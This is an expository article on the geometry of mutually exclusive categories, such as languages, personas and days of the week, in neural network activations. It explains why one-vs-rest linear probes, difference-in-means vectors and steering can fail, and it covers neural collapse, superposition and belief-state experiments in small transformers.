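# How neural networks represent mutually exclusive categories, and what linear methods miss

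## One-of-many variables and the shapes they could take inside a network

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. The language it answers in is a categorical variable, which takes exactly one of K values at a time. If the possible languages are Dutch, German, English and Swedish, K is four, and a model that slips from Dutch into German is no longer writing Dutch. The persona the model speaks as and the identity of the user it is talking to are also categorical variables.

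A network's internal state must differ between a Dutch answer and a German one, or the network would produce the same words. With only two languages, the simplest difference is a shift from one point to another. Four languages could be arranged in many more ways, such as in a row, at the corners of a tetrahedron, or at four unrelated points. The common methods for reading and changing a model's internal state do not work equally well for all of these arrangements.

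### Activations and the output layer

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which adds to the numbers in it. An activation is the list at one layer and one token position. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so activations have distances and angles between them and can form shapes, as in ordinary geometry. The Dutch centroid is the average of all activations from Dutch text.

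After the last layer the model has to turn an activation into a choice of word. The output layer, or unembedding layer, holds one vector γ(y) for each token y in the vocabulary. The model takes the dot product of the final activation λ(x) with each of these vectors, which gives every token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), with the sum running over all tokens y′.

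The model's output depends only on the dot products between activations and output vectors. If we stretch or skew the space of output vectors and make the compensating change to the activations, the model behaves exactly as before. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that training therefore does not determine which directions are orthogonal. Whether two directions count as orthogonal depends on how we choose to measure angles. A common choice is to measure them after whitening, a linear transformation of the space that makes its coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance.

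### The linear representation hypothesis

Most work on the subject starts from the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues popularised a version of it in 2022, in which neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space, meaning one-dimensional lines through the origin. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some features are. Several counterexamples contradict the strong version, but the weak version is hard to refute because it allows for features that are not directions.

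Park and colleagues distinguish three readings of the hypothesis, even for a single concept such as the contrast between English and French. In the subspace reading, the differences between matching English and French words all lie along one line. In the measurement reading, a linear function of the activation gives the log-odds that the output is French. In the intervention reading, adding a fixed vector turns English output into French and changes nothing else. Park and colleagues proved that, at the softmax layer, versions of the subspace reading imply the other two.

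Their proofs cover yes/no concepts because they define a concept by pairs of words that differ in only one respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Each pair yields one difference vector, and the concept counts as linear if all these vectors point the same way. A variable with four values has six pairwise differences instead of one, and they are not independent. For example, the step from English to Dutch equals the step from English to German plus the step from German to Dutch.

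The theory also assigns right angles only to concepts that can vary independently. Language and gender qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English–French and English–Russian do not, as Park and colleagues note, because no output is both French and Russian. The binary theory therefore gives no angle for the values of one categorical variable. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to categories, which they describe as polytopes, flat-sided solids with one corner per value.

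### Candidate shapes for four languages

The centroids for English, German, Dutch and Swedish could each have their own direction, at right angles to the other three. In suitable coordinates, English is at (1,0,0,0), German is at (0,1,0,0), and so on. The origin then represents "no language", and the geometry allows Dutch and German to both be fully on.

Another possibility is a simplex, a shape with K corners that spans K−1 dimensions. For four languages this is a tetrahedron, such as the one with corners at (1,1,1), (1,−1,−1), (−1,1,−1) and (−1,−1,1). In a regular tetrahedron, the vectors from the centre to any two corners have a cosine of −1/3. The geometry therefore builds in the exclusion, because moving towards Dutch also means moving away from the other three languages.

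These two proposals are easy to confuse because the tips of four orthogonal arrows of equal length are all the same distance apart, so they also form a regular tetrahedron. The proposals differ in where the zero point is and whether "no language" is a meaningful state in the model. Angles become less useful for telling them apart as the number of values, K, grows. The cosine between corners is −1/(K−1), which is about −0.01 for a hundred values, so the corners are nearly at right angles.

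Any four points that do not share a plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, so the claim that four languages form one is informative only if it includes something more, such as roughly equal edges or points inside the solid that behave as mixtures of the corners. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined these same four languages in the output-layer word vectors of three models. They found what they call a "simplex-like" structure, but related languages were closer together, so if the languages form a tetrahedron, its edges are unequal.

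The languages could also lie in some order. On a line, which needs only one dimension, Dutch might sit between English and German, reflecting how similar the languages are. On a circle, which needs two dimensions, each language would have two neighbours and one opposite. A circle is a simple manifold, a smooth and possibly curved surface. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles in the models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Unlike days and months, though, languages don't repeat in a fixed order. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering many-valued concepts from activations, applies its curved-manifold methods only to concepts with ordered values and leaves unordered ones, such as animals, for later.

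Finally, the four languages might form separate clusters with no further structure. An activation would count as Dutch because it lies near other Dutch activations. One could still draw a line between two centroids, but a point halfway along it would not represent anything, and the step from English to Dutch would be of no use when starting from Swedish. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Varma and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. It treats each concept as a cloud of points, assumes no formula for the cloud's shape, and describes it only through similarities between pairs of points.

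### Belief states and concept geometry

The words "warm water is" could open an English sentence or a Dutch one. A good predictor should give both languages some probability at that point, perhaps 0.6 for English and 0.4 for Dutch. If the next word is "lekker", Dutch for "nice", the sentence is Dutch. A belief state is the probability distribution over the values of a hidden variable, here the language, given the text so far.

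The possible belief states over four languages always form a tetrahedron, because four non-negative numbers that sum to one have three degrees of freedom. Each corner stands for certainty about one language, and "warm water is" belongs on the edge between English and Dutch. A point's four probabilities are its barycentric coordinates, the weights that express it as a mixture of the corners. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small models on synthetic sequences for which they could compute the ideal belief state exactly. They then fitted a map b ≈ Wa + c from the activation a to the belief state b, and recovered the predicted geometry.

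The concept geometry is the arrangement of the values themselves in activation space, for instance whether Dutch lies nearer to German than to Swedish. A linear read-out of the belief state leaves this geometry largely open, because a stretch and a shift can map a tetrahedron with Dutch and German squeezed together onto a regular one. It rules out only degenerate arrangements. If Dutch lay exactly halfway between English and German, and uncertain states lay at the matching mixture of centroids, then "certainly Dutch" and "equally likely to be English or German" would be the same point, and no read-out could distinguish them.

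In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) gives the clearest case of two models with similarly recoverable belief states but different concept geometry. Jerpelea trained one small model on text generated under the influence of a hidden variable with eight values, which could move only to a neighbouring value on a ring. A second model learned from text in which the variable jumped to any other value at random. On the ring text, a linear map recovered the belief state from both models to a similar degree, explaining 49 and 41 percent of the variance, but the centroids followed the order of the ring only in the first model. This is one setup, without any intervention on the models, but it shows that evidence about belief states cannot replace evidence about concept geometry.

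### The standard linear tools

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a label from activations. The simplest kind for a categorical variable is the one-vs-rest probe. A probe for Dutch, for example, computes w·a + b for an activation a and classifies the sentence as Dutch if the result is above zero. Four languages need four such probes, and because each is trained separately, two may give a positive result for the same sentence, or none may.

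A multiclass probe computes all K scores together, z = Wa + b, and picks the value with the highest score. It therefore always returns exactly one value, as a one-of-many variable requires. The choice between Dutch and German now depends on the difference between their scores, and no score has to clear a fixed threshold. This extra freedom matters for some arrangements of the centroids, including the row in which Dutch sits between two other languages.

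The difference-in-means vector is the mean activation of one group of examples minus the mean of another, so it needs no training. With two groups there is only one such vector, up to its sign. With four languages the researcher has to decide what to subtract from the Dutch mean, and subtracting the English mean gives a different vector from subtracting the average of the other three. People often use the result for steering, which means changing activations while the model runs to change its output. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* why probe weights should not be used the same way, even though they are also a list of d numbers. If one changes the coordinates of activation space with a matrix A, a difference vector v becomes Av, while the probe weights w have to become A⁻ᵀw to give the same readings. Probe weights measure activations,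 and treating them as a displacement requires first choosing a way to measure lengths and angles.

Principal component analysis (PCA) works without labels. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Most published pictures of circles and clusters plot two or three of these components. Such plots can hide structure or show structure that is partly an artefact. In the weekday data from Engels and colleagues, the first component mostly measures intensity, and the circle appears in the second and third. In Jerpelea's model, the top two components showed a ring, but it was partly an artefact because activations just after a switch still carried traces of the previous value, and averaging pulled neighbours together. Once Jerpelea removed those tokens, the ring disappeared from the top two components,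 although a direct search still found it in another plane.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the dictionary units, so most units stay at zero on any given token. Whether each language gets its own unit depends on how the languages' directions are arranged and how often the variable is absent. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) shows that mutually exclusive categories are stable units if their directions are orthogonal. For other arrangements, Dorrell's guarantee requires all the categories to be off at once at least half the time. That is plausible for kinds of animal but not for language, since nearly every token of ordinary text is in some language.

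Engels and colleagues used SAEs to look for features that need several dimensions, by grouping similar dictionary directions. Their definition excludes any feature that splits into parts that never occur together, such as their example of "breed of dog", which forms a simplex with one corner per breed. This kind of search can find circles, but it is not designed to find the tetrahedron.

### Three senses of "linear"

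A good deal of the disagreement about these shapes comes from the word "linear", which people use for at least three properties.

A variable can be called linear if a linear map can read it, but this depends on the map and on how the variable is labeled. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, which suggested a non-linear code, but probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99 percent.

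A variable may also be linear in the sense that it varies only within a flat subspace of few dimensions. The limit on dimensions matters because every set of activations fits in the full space. The subspace need not pass through the origin; if an offset vector shifts it away, it is called affine. By the standards in *MAxBench*, everything about the concept should be recoverable from the subspace, and nothing unrelated should be.

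In the narrowest sense, "linear" means that the variable is one-dimensional, a single line. Engels and colleagues use this sense in their title, and they say in a footnote that their circles are linear in the flat-subspace sense. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that his team's earlier definition had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they add and scale as vectors do. He considers the second claim much more important, because most current methods would need rethinking if it failed, whereas features with several dimensions would require little change.

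None of these properties guarantees the others. A circle lies in a flat plane, and linear probes can read it, but it is not one-dimensional. Four languages represented as points along a line are one-dimensional, but no single threshold picks out a language in the middle. Adding features as vectors does not make them easy to read either. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider a network that stores many features as a sum of vectors, with at most k active at once. The number of dimensions it needs grows in proportion to k if any decoding method is allowed, but almost as fast as the square of k if the decoder has to be linear.

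### Monitoring and steering

Being able to read the persona may be enough for someone who wants to monitor a model, for example to raise an alarm when it drops its usual one. The choice of probe still matters, because a one-vs-rest probe for the usual persona treats all the others as a single group, and those may not all lie on the same side of the usual one.

Steering requires more than probing, because the model has to use the property to produce its output. Lee and colleagues stress that a successful probe does not show this. The shape also determines where a steering vector moves the activation. Suppose an engineer computes the vector from English to Dutch and adds it to the activation of a model that is writing German. If the languages are corners of a tetrahedron, the result has weight 1 on German, 1 on Dutch and −1 on English, which lies outside the tetrahedron and matches no belief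 state. If the languages sit in a row in the order English, Dutch, German, the same vector moves the activation past German and further from Dutch.

Marinov and colleagues tried additive steering between languages. As they increased the steering strength, the probabilities of individual target words moved in the expected direction, but their control over the generated text was limited. They attribute this to tokenization and token-by-token generation, but they did not test whether the shape of the language variable also contributes.

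## What theory predicts, and which linear readers must fail

We can derive some of these shapes from how networks are trained, and some failures of the linear tools from geometry alone. Neither derivation requires an experiment on a language model, but the theory of training relies on assumptions that language models violate.

### Why K values need only K−1 dimensions

A softmax classifier for four languages computes four scores, z_k = w_k·a + b_k, from an activation a. Adding the same number to all four scores doesn't change the output, because it multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. The output therefore depends only on the differences between scores, and three of them (German minus English, Dutch minus English, Swedish minus English) determine the rest. Each difference depends on the activation through one vector, such as w_German − w_English. These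 three vectors span at most three dimensions, and the part of the activation orthogonal to them doesn't affect the output. In general, the output of a softmax classifier for K values depends on at most K−1 dimensions of the activation.

A classifier over four languages needs three dimensions if it must be able to produce every possible probability distribution, because the log-odds between four languages are three independent numbers. Picking the most likely language can take fewer. Two dimensions are enough for any number of values if each value is represented by a different point on a circle centered at the origin and its score is the dot product of the current representation with that point, because the correct value then always scores highest. A variable with K values could therefore take up fewer than K−1 dimensions if the network is nearly always certain of its value.

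Because of the same cancellation, adding one fixed vector to all the weight vectors w_k doesn't change the output. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, removes this freedom. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* that, with this penalty, the weight vectors at the minimum always sum to zero.

### Orthogonal arrows and the simplex

Take K unit vectors at right angles, e_1 to e_K, where e_k has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. Their mean is m = (1/K, …, 1/K). Subtracting it gives u_k = e_k − m, and a short calculation gives the angles:

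u_k·u_k = 1 − 2/K + 1/K = (K−1)/K

u_j·u_k = 0 − 2/K + 1/K = −1/K, for j ≠ k

The cosine between any two of the new vectors is the second number divided by the first, −1/(K−1). For four languages, English moves from (1,0,0,0) to (3/4, −1/4, −1/4, −1/4), and every pair has a cosine of −1/3, so the four vectors end at the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

Subtracting the mean only moves the origin, so the vector from one language to another stays the same: u_2 − u_1 = e_2 − e_1. The angles measured from the origin do change, so a researcher who centres the data before measuring them will find a simplex even if the original vectors were orthogonal.

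A "none of these" state, for instance on a page of numbers, would tell the two apart. With orthogonal arrows this state sits at the origin. An even four-way uncertainty sits at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), half a unit away, so the model can represent "no language" and "could be any of the four" differently. A tetrahedron without an extra dimension has no separate place for "none". The natural spot is the centre, which is also where even uncertainty belongs. (A softmax over the four languages would not register the difference in either case, because it always divides the whole probability among them.)

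Magnitudes can also help show whether the languages are arrows or corners of a simplex. Suppose some texts are weakly Dutch and others strongly Dutch. If the languages are arrows, the Dutch activations spread out along a line through the origin, as do the German ones, and the lines meet at the origin, outside the three-dimensional space that contains the four tips. If the languages are corners of a simplex with its zero at the centre, the lines meet at that centre, inside the simplex.

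Finding a meaningful zero for an attribute requires examples that lack it. For a feature such as "is an animal", Park and colleagues proved that a perfect linear representation would have the same dot product with every animal word, and that one can choose the origin so that its dot product with every other word is zero. This gives the feature a length as well as a direction. In practice, they use the vocabulary's average word vector as the origin, so a random word scores close to zero on any feature. This choice of origin suits a feature that most words lack better than it suits language.

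### Neural collapse

Image classifiers often learn to arrange their classes as a regular simplex, although their training objective doesn't explicitly specify one. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 models, using three types of network and seven standard image datasets, and continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. They found a set of changes they call neural collapse. The last-layer activations of each class converged towards their centroid. Measured from the average over all classes, the centroids approached equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(K−1) between each pair for K classes. The classifier's weight vectors lined up with the centroids, and the classifier came to assign each image to the class with the nearest centroid.

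The average dot product between K unit vectors cannot be lower than −1/(K−1). This is because the squared length of their sum equals K plus the dot products of all K(K−1) ordered pairs, and a squared length cannot be negative. The average reaches this limit only when the vectors sum to zero. If the data are symmetric across classes, and wider separation keeps lowering the loss, training could plausibly end with every pair of class vectors exactly at the limit.

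Papyan and colleagues subtracted the global mean before measuring the angles. Orthogonal vectors would give the same result after that subtraction, so the result is not evidence for a simplex over orthogonality.

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions for neural collapse and explain how language models break each of them:

- The number of classes must not exceed the number of dimensions plus one. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 among about 128,000, far more than their activations have dimensions.
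- All classes must be equally common, which words are not.
- The same input must always have the same label. In TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, only three quarters of the stories that open with "Once upon a time" continue with a comma.
- Training must go on well past the point of zero error. Language models rarely see their data more than a few times.

Wu and Papyan trained small language models, of 3 to 205 million parameters, on TinyStories. As width and training increased, the activations that preceded the same token clustered more tightly, and the clusters' centroids spread more evenly over a sphere. The centroids could not form a simplex because there were 29,233 tokens and at most 1,024 dimensions. The remaining similarity between centroids seemed to concentrate in particular pairs of tokens.

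The classes in this theory are the labels that a network is trained to output. Four languages would easily satisfy the condition on dimensions, but the theory does not cover them. A language model is trained to output tokens, and language is a property of the context that affects thousands of them. Tight clusters in the training data also do not guarantee tight clusters in new data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports an image classifier whose activations collapse on the training images but not on test images.

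### From next tokens to hidden categories

The analysis by Zhao and colleagues gets closer to such variables. It starts from a table that records, for each context in the training data, which tokens ever follow it. In the limit of long training, contexts with the same set of next tokens end up pointing in the same direction, even if the tokens occur with different frequencies. For other contexts, similarity depends on how much the sets overlap. If s_i is a list of ones and zeros marking the tokens that follow context i, |s_i| is the number of ones, and V is the size of the vocabulary, then the dot product between the activations for contexts i and j is roughly proportional to

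s_i·s_j − |s_i||s_j| / V.

We can use this formula to work out the geometry of four idealised languages. Suppose each has 100 words that no other language uses, so the vocabulary size V is 400, and any of a language's words can follow any context in that language. Two Dutch contexts then have a dot product of 100 − 25 = 75, while a Dutch and a German context have a dot product of 0 − 25 = −25. The cosine between contexts in different languages is therefore −25/75 = −1/3, so the four languages sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, even though no one labelled the texts by language.

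If Dutch and German share 40 of their 100 words, V drops to 360, the cosine between Dutch and German contexts rises to about 0.17, and the cosine for every other pair falls to about −0.38. The contexts still form a tetrahedron, but the edge between Dutch and German is shorter than the others, much like the unequal tetrahedron that Marinov and colleagues found in the output vectors of real models. On this account, edge lengths would reflect shared vocabulary and would rarely all be equal.

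*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes hidden concepts in general as principal components of the same table after centring. In the idealised example without shared words, the centred table again has exactly K−1 = 3 components, all equally strong.

The assumptions are strong here too. Zhao and colleagues treat the activation for each context as a free variable that training can move anywhere, instead of something a network has to compute. They also assume at least V−1 dimensions and training that reaches the lowest possible loss. One of the transformers they used to check the theory had 128 dimensions for a vocabulary of 104 tokens. In a real corpus, a long context almost never occurs twice, so it has only one observed next token, and the analysis reduces to neural collapse over tokens. The theory then predicts that two Dutch contexts with different next words end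 up as far apart as a Dutch and a German one, and that the last layer no longer represents the language.

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied this puzzle in small transformers. In their simplest experiment, each input named a shade of a colour and a variety of a shape, plus a serial number that made the input unique. The correct output was one of eight labels such as "red circle". The loss took no account of attributes that labels shared. Early in training, the activations for two inputs were nonetheless more similar the more attributes the inputs shared. After thousands of passes through the data, this structure had weakened, and the activations for the eight labels were closer to being equally far apart. Training on two artificial grammars produced a similar sequence, although with the more complex grammar some of the early structure survived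 to the end.

In the idealised versions of both phases, averaging over colour puts the four shapes at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so the shape centroids alone would not show this change. The distances between individual labels would. Early on, a red circle is closer to a blue circle than to a blue square, but after the collapse it is equally far from both. The early arrangement also needs only four dimensions, one for the two colours and three for the four shapes, while eight equidistant labels need seven.

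Language models stop training long before a ten-thousandth pass over their data, so they might stay in the early phase, where shared attributes still affect the geometry. This is a guess, because the experiments repeated the same examples many times, and Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens when most of the data are new. They also found that the geometry of the labels was generally strongest near the output, while shared attributes could remain visible in earlier layers. A simplex measured in the output vectors therefore may not be present in the middle layers.

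### Features that are never active together

Another line of theory concerns superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it using a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. One experiment used two pairs of features and two dimensions, with at most one feature in each pair active at a time. The networks represented the two features in each pair as opposite directions.

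If A points to +1 and B to −1, an activation of 0.7 means that A is active with strength 0.7. The read-out for B gives −0.7, which the ReLU turns into zero. Because A and B are mutually exclusive, they are never active together and so never cancel each other out, as independent features sometimes would.

A network with K features and K−1 dimensions must drop one direction. Elhage and colleagues argue that the best one to drop is (1, 1, …, 1) when the features are equally important and rarely active. Removing it is the same as subtracting the mean from K orthogonal vectors, so it leaves a regular simplex.

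Unlike the language of a text, the exclusive features in these experiments are usually all off, and an active feature can have any strength between 0 and 1. The networks also had to reconstruct their input, whereas a language model has to predict what comes next. The prediction of opposite directions holds only when a network has too few dimensions to make all its features orthogonal. Whether four languages have to share dimensions in a real model depends on what else the model stores.

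Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that the same data can produce different arrangements of features depending on how many dimensions are available. They gave small networks of the same kind 12 features whose correlations followed a ring, so that each feature tended to occur with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the features lay on a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, and with twelve they were orthogonal.

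Exclusivity also depends on the unit of text. A date names only one month, but a passage that mentions November is more likely than most to mention December too. When Prieto and colleagues trained networks to compress lists of the words in passages of Wikipedia, the networks represented the months as a circle because of these correlations. Values that are mutually exclusive at each token can therefore be positively correlated in the inputs of a network that represents whole passages.

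### What a single threshold cannot separate

Two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension are hard to read linearly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes two such features, A and B, that are rarely active. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Probing is easier because a probe only has to decide which feature is active, not how strongly. But the pair has three states, which lie on a line in the order B, neither, A.

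A linear one-vs-rest probe cannot pick out the middle of three tight clusters at −1, 0 and 1. The probe computes wx + b, which would have to be positive at 0 and negative at the other two points. The first condition gives b > 0. The others give −w + b < 0 and w + b < 0, and adding these gives 2b < 0, a contradiction. If the clusters are equally large, the best possible probe is right two thirds of the time, no better than always answering "no". *Multiclass Learning Approaches* (2012) calls this kind of limit an approximation error, the lowest error that any classifier of a given type can reach. More data would not reduce it.

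A multiclass probe with the scores −x − 0.5, 0 and x − 0.5 gets all three clusters right:

| Cluster at | Score for left | Score for middle | Score for right | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | left |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | middle |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | right |

The score for the middle value never changes. It wins at 0 because both of the others are negative there.

Even the right kind of probe can miss the middle value if one fits each score to a target of 1 or 0 by least squares, which is a common shortcut. For three equal clusters, this gives a flat score of 1/3 for the middle value and 1/3 ± x/2 for the outer two, so one of the outer values wins everywhere except at exactly 0, where all three tie. This effect is known as masking, and according to lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, it is not uncommon with a moderate number of classes and few dimensions.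 Breheny writes, in slides for a course on statistical modelling, that discriminant analysis and multinomial logistic regression avoid it.

The three points are a special case of a general rule. Points are in convex position if none of them is a weighted average of the others. Tight clusters allow a one-vs-rest linear probe for every value exactly when their centroids are in convex position. If the Dutch centroid is a weighted average of the other centroids, any linear score at the Dutch centroid is the same weighted average of the scores at the others. A Dutch probe must give the other centroids negative scores, so it gives Dutch a negative score too. Conversely, if a centroid is not a weighted average of the others, a hyperplane separates it from them, by the separating hyperplane theorem.

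Corners of a simplex and points on a circle are in convex position, so a linear threshold can separate each point from the rest. The same is true of any K points that span K−1 dimensions, however uneven the distances between them. One-vs-rest probes are therefore unlikely to fail completely on four languages in a space with thousands of dimensions. Failure is more likely when many values share a few dimensions, as the steps of an ordered scale might, or when there is a "none of these" state. A single threshold can pick out "none" when it is at the origin and the other values are orthogonal arrows, but not when it is at the centre of a simplex, where it is the average of all the corners. Researchers can use this difference to tell the two arrangements apart.

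One-vs-rest probes can also fail when the points are only close to collinear. If the middle point in the example sits 0.1 above the line, a one-vs-rest probe can separate it from the others, but the boundary passes within 0.05 of the cluster centers on either side. Clusters that extend farther than that vertically will overlap the boundary. The multiclass probe still has a margin of about 0.5.

### What a multiclass probe can separate

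A multiclass probe can separate any set of distinct clusters if they are tight enough. Write c_k for the centroid of value k and use the scores

z_k = c_k·a − |c_k|²/2 = (|a|² − |a − c_k|²)/2.

The term |a|² is the same for every value, so the highest score belongs to the nearest centroid. The probe makes no errors if each activation's distance from its own centroid is less than half the smallest distance between any two centroids. For centroids at −1, 0 and 1, the formula gives the three scores in the table. The argument holds for any arrangement of centroids, including rows, circles, simplices and unstructured points.

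Real clusters may not be tight in this sense. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* measured how the activations of about a thousand words move when the surrounding prompt changes. Each word moved in its own direction, and the most common direction accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the variation. This spread does no harm if it runs parallel to the boundaries between values. A trained probe may succeed where the nearest-centroid rule fails, because the probe can discount directions in which activations vary for unrelated reasons, while the rule counts all directions equally.

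### Codes that defeat both

A multiclass probe assigns each value a single convex region, because the region is the overlap of several half-spaces. A value that consists of scattered clusters may not fit into one such region. Suppose a model represents the language of a question and the language of its own answer, each English or Dutch, as two independent features that add as vectors. The four combinations lie at (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−1,−1). If the variable is whether the two languages match, "match" consists of (1,1) and (−1,−1), and "mismatch" consists of the other two points, a pattern known as XOR, or exclusive or.

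With two values, a multiclass probe also reduces to one threshold on the difference between its scores, D(a) = v·a + c. D must be positive at both "match" points, where its values sum to 2c, so c must be positive. D must also be negative at both "mismatch" points, where its values again sum to 2c, so c must be negative. No linear probe can meet both conditions, and the best one classifies three of the four clusters correctly. The difference-in-means vector also fails, because both centroids lie at the origin, which makes the vector zero.

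The colour of a stone in the Othello experiment has this structure. A black stone is "mine" when black is to move and "yours" when white is, so colour combines two other variables in the same way as a match between languages does. This fits the poor results of the probes for black and white. A multiclass probe works if it has four labels, one per cluster, and we can merge the labels afterwards. The problem also depends on the four clusters forming a flat parallelogram, which they do when two features simply add. If some layer also computes the match as a separate feature, the clusters form a tetrahedron instead, and a single threshold is enough.

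Length can also carry a value. Suppose activations for one value have length 1 and those for another have length 2, each pointing in all directions. For any short activation a, both 2a and −2a are long ones, and a is three quarters of the first plus one quarter of the second. A linear score that is negative at both long points is therefore negative at a. Again both centroids are at the origin. A probe that has access to the squared length of the activation can separate the two values. Length is an obstacle only when the directions vary. If all activations lie along one ray, then lengths of 1, 2 and 3 are three points on a line, and an ordinary multiclass probe can tell them apart.

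### What a perfect probe leaves open

If a multiclass probe makes no errors, the values occupy separable regions. Its accuracy is 100 percent whether three clusters lie in a row or at the corners of an equilateral triangle. That accuracy contains no information about the order of the values, because renaming them would not change it, and almost none about distance, because moving a cluster from position 1 to position 100 would not change it either. A probe's errors can be more informative about distance. If it often confuses Dutch with German but rarely with English, the Dutch and German clusters probably overlap.

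A nearest-centroid probe's labels also don't show which path was taken between two values. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle. One route from Monday to Wednesday follows the circle through Tuesday. Another is a straight line, whose midpoint lies in the same direction as Tuesday but only 62 percent as far from the centre. The probe labels both routes Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday. If the model's own activations always stay close to the circle, the model never produces the middle of the straight line, but the probe labels it Tuesday with no sign that it is unusual.

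## Training experiments with a known hidden variable

Nobody can calculate exactly how probable each language or persona is at a given word in ordinary text, so a researcher who finds a shape in a model's activations has no correct answer to compare it with. Several groups have avoided this problem by generating training data from a hidden variable they control, training a small model on that data, and comparing the model's activations with the exact belief state.

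### Hidden Markov models and belief updating

The data usually come from a hidden Markov model, a random process with an unobserved state. At each step, the process stays in its current state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and emits a token. Many of these experiments use Mess3, a process with states 1, 2 and 3 and tokens A, B and C. In one version, it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each other state with probability 0.15. It then emits the token matching the resulting state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.6, and each other token with probability 0.2.

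Someone who knows these numbers but sees only the tokens can work out the belief state with Bayes' rule. At first, each state has probability 1/3. Token A is three times as likely to come from state 1 as from either of the others, so after an A the belief state is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

Each further token updates the belief in two steps. The first step accounts for a possible move between states by changing each state's probability from p to 0.7p + 0.15(1 − p), which turns the belief into (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). The second step multiplies each probability by the probability that the state emits the observed token, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the token is B, the products are 0.096, 0.156 and 0.052, and the belief becomes (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). Seeing B before A gives (0.51, 0.32, 0.17), because recent tokens count for more.

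All these belief states lie in a triangle with one corner per state. Each token moves every point of the triangle by a fixed rule, so the beliefs possible after an A form a shrunken, distorted copy of the whole set. The same is true for B and C. Each copy contains three smaller copies, and so on, which makes the set a fractal.

A language or persona would change much less often than this. Shai and colleagues suggest, but do not test, treating different users as separate processes that never turn into one another, so that a model has to infer from the text which user it is dealing with.

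### The triangle in a small transformer

In their 2024 experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a version of Mess3 that changes state less often. A linear map from the last layer's 64-number activations to the belief state reproduced the fractal in fine detail.

The experiments included controls because a map with 64 inputs might be flexible enough to produce the desired picture from unrelated data. A map fitted on 20 percent of the data worked about as well on the other 80 percent. A map fitted after shuffling which belief belonged to which sequence sent every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

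In Mess3, the belief state and the next-token probabilities determine each other, so this result can't show that the model represents anything beyond its next prediction. A second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ, can test this because many of its 36 possible belief states give the same next-token prediction. The distances between the model's representations of these states closely followed the distances between the true beliefs, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for the distances between next-token predictions.

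However, this geometry appeared only in the combined activations of all the layers. No single layer represented it well, so a probe on one layer could have missed a belief state that the network represents.

Training does not have to produce a linear representation. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly, even though the belief state cannot be read linearly from it. They did not test whether their own models use the belief state to make predictions.

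### How attention builds the belief

Each step of Bayesian updating needs the result of the previous step, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. At each position, an attention head adds up vectors from the current and earlier positions, using nonnegative weights that sum to one. In a one-layer network, each of those vectors depends only on a single token and its position, so none of them contains a running belief.

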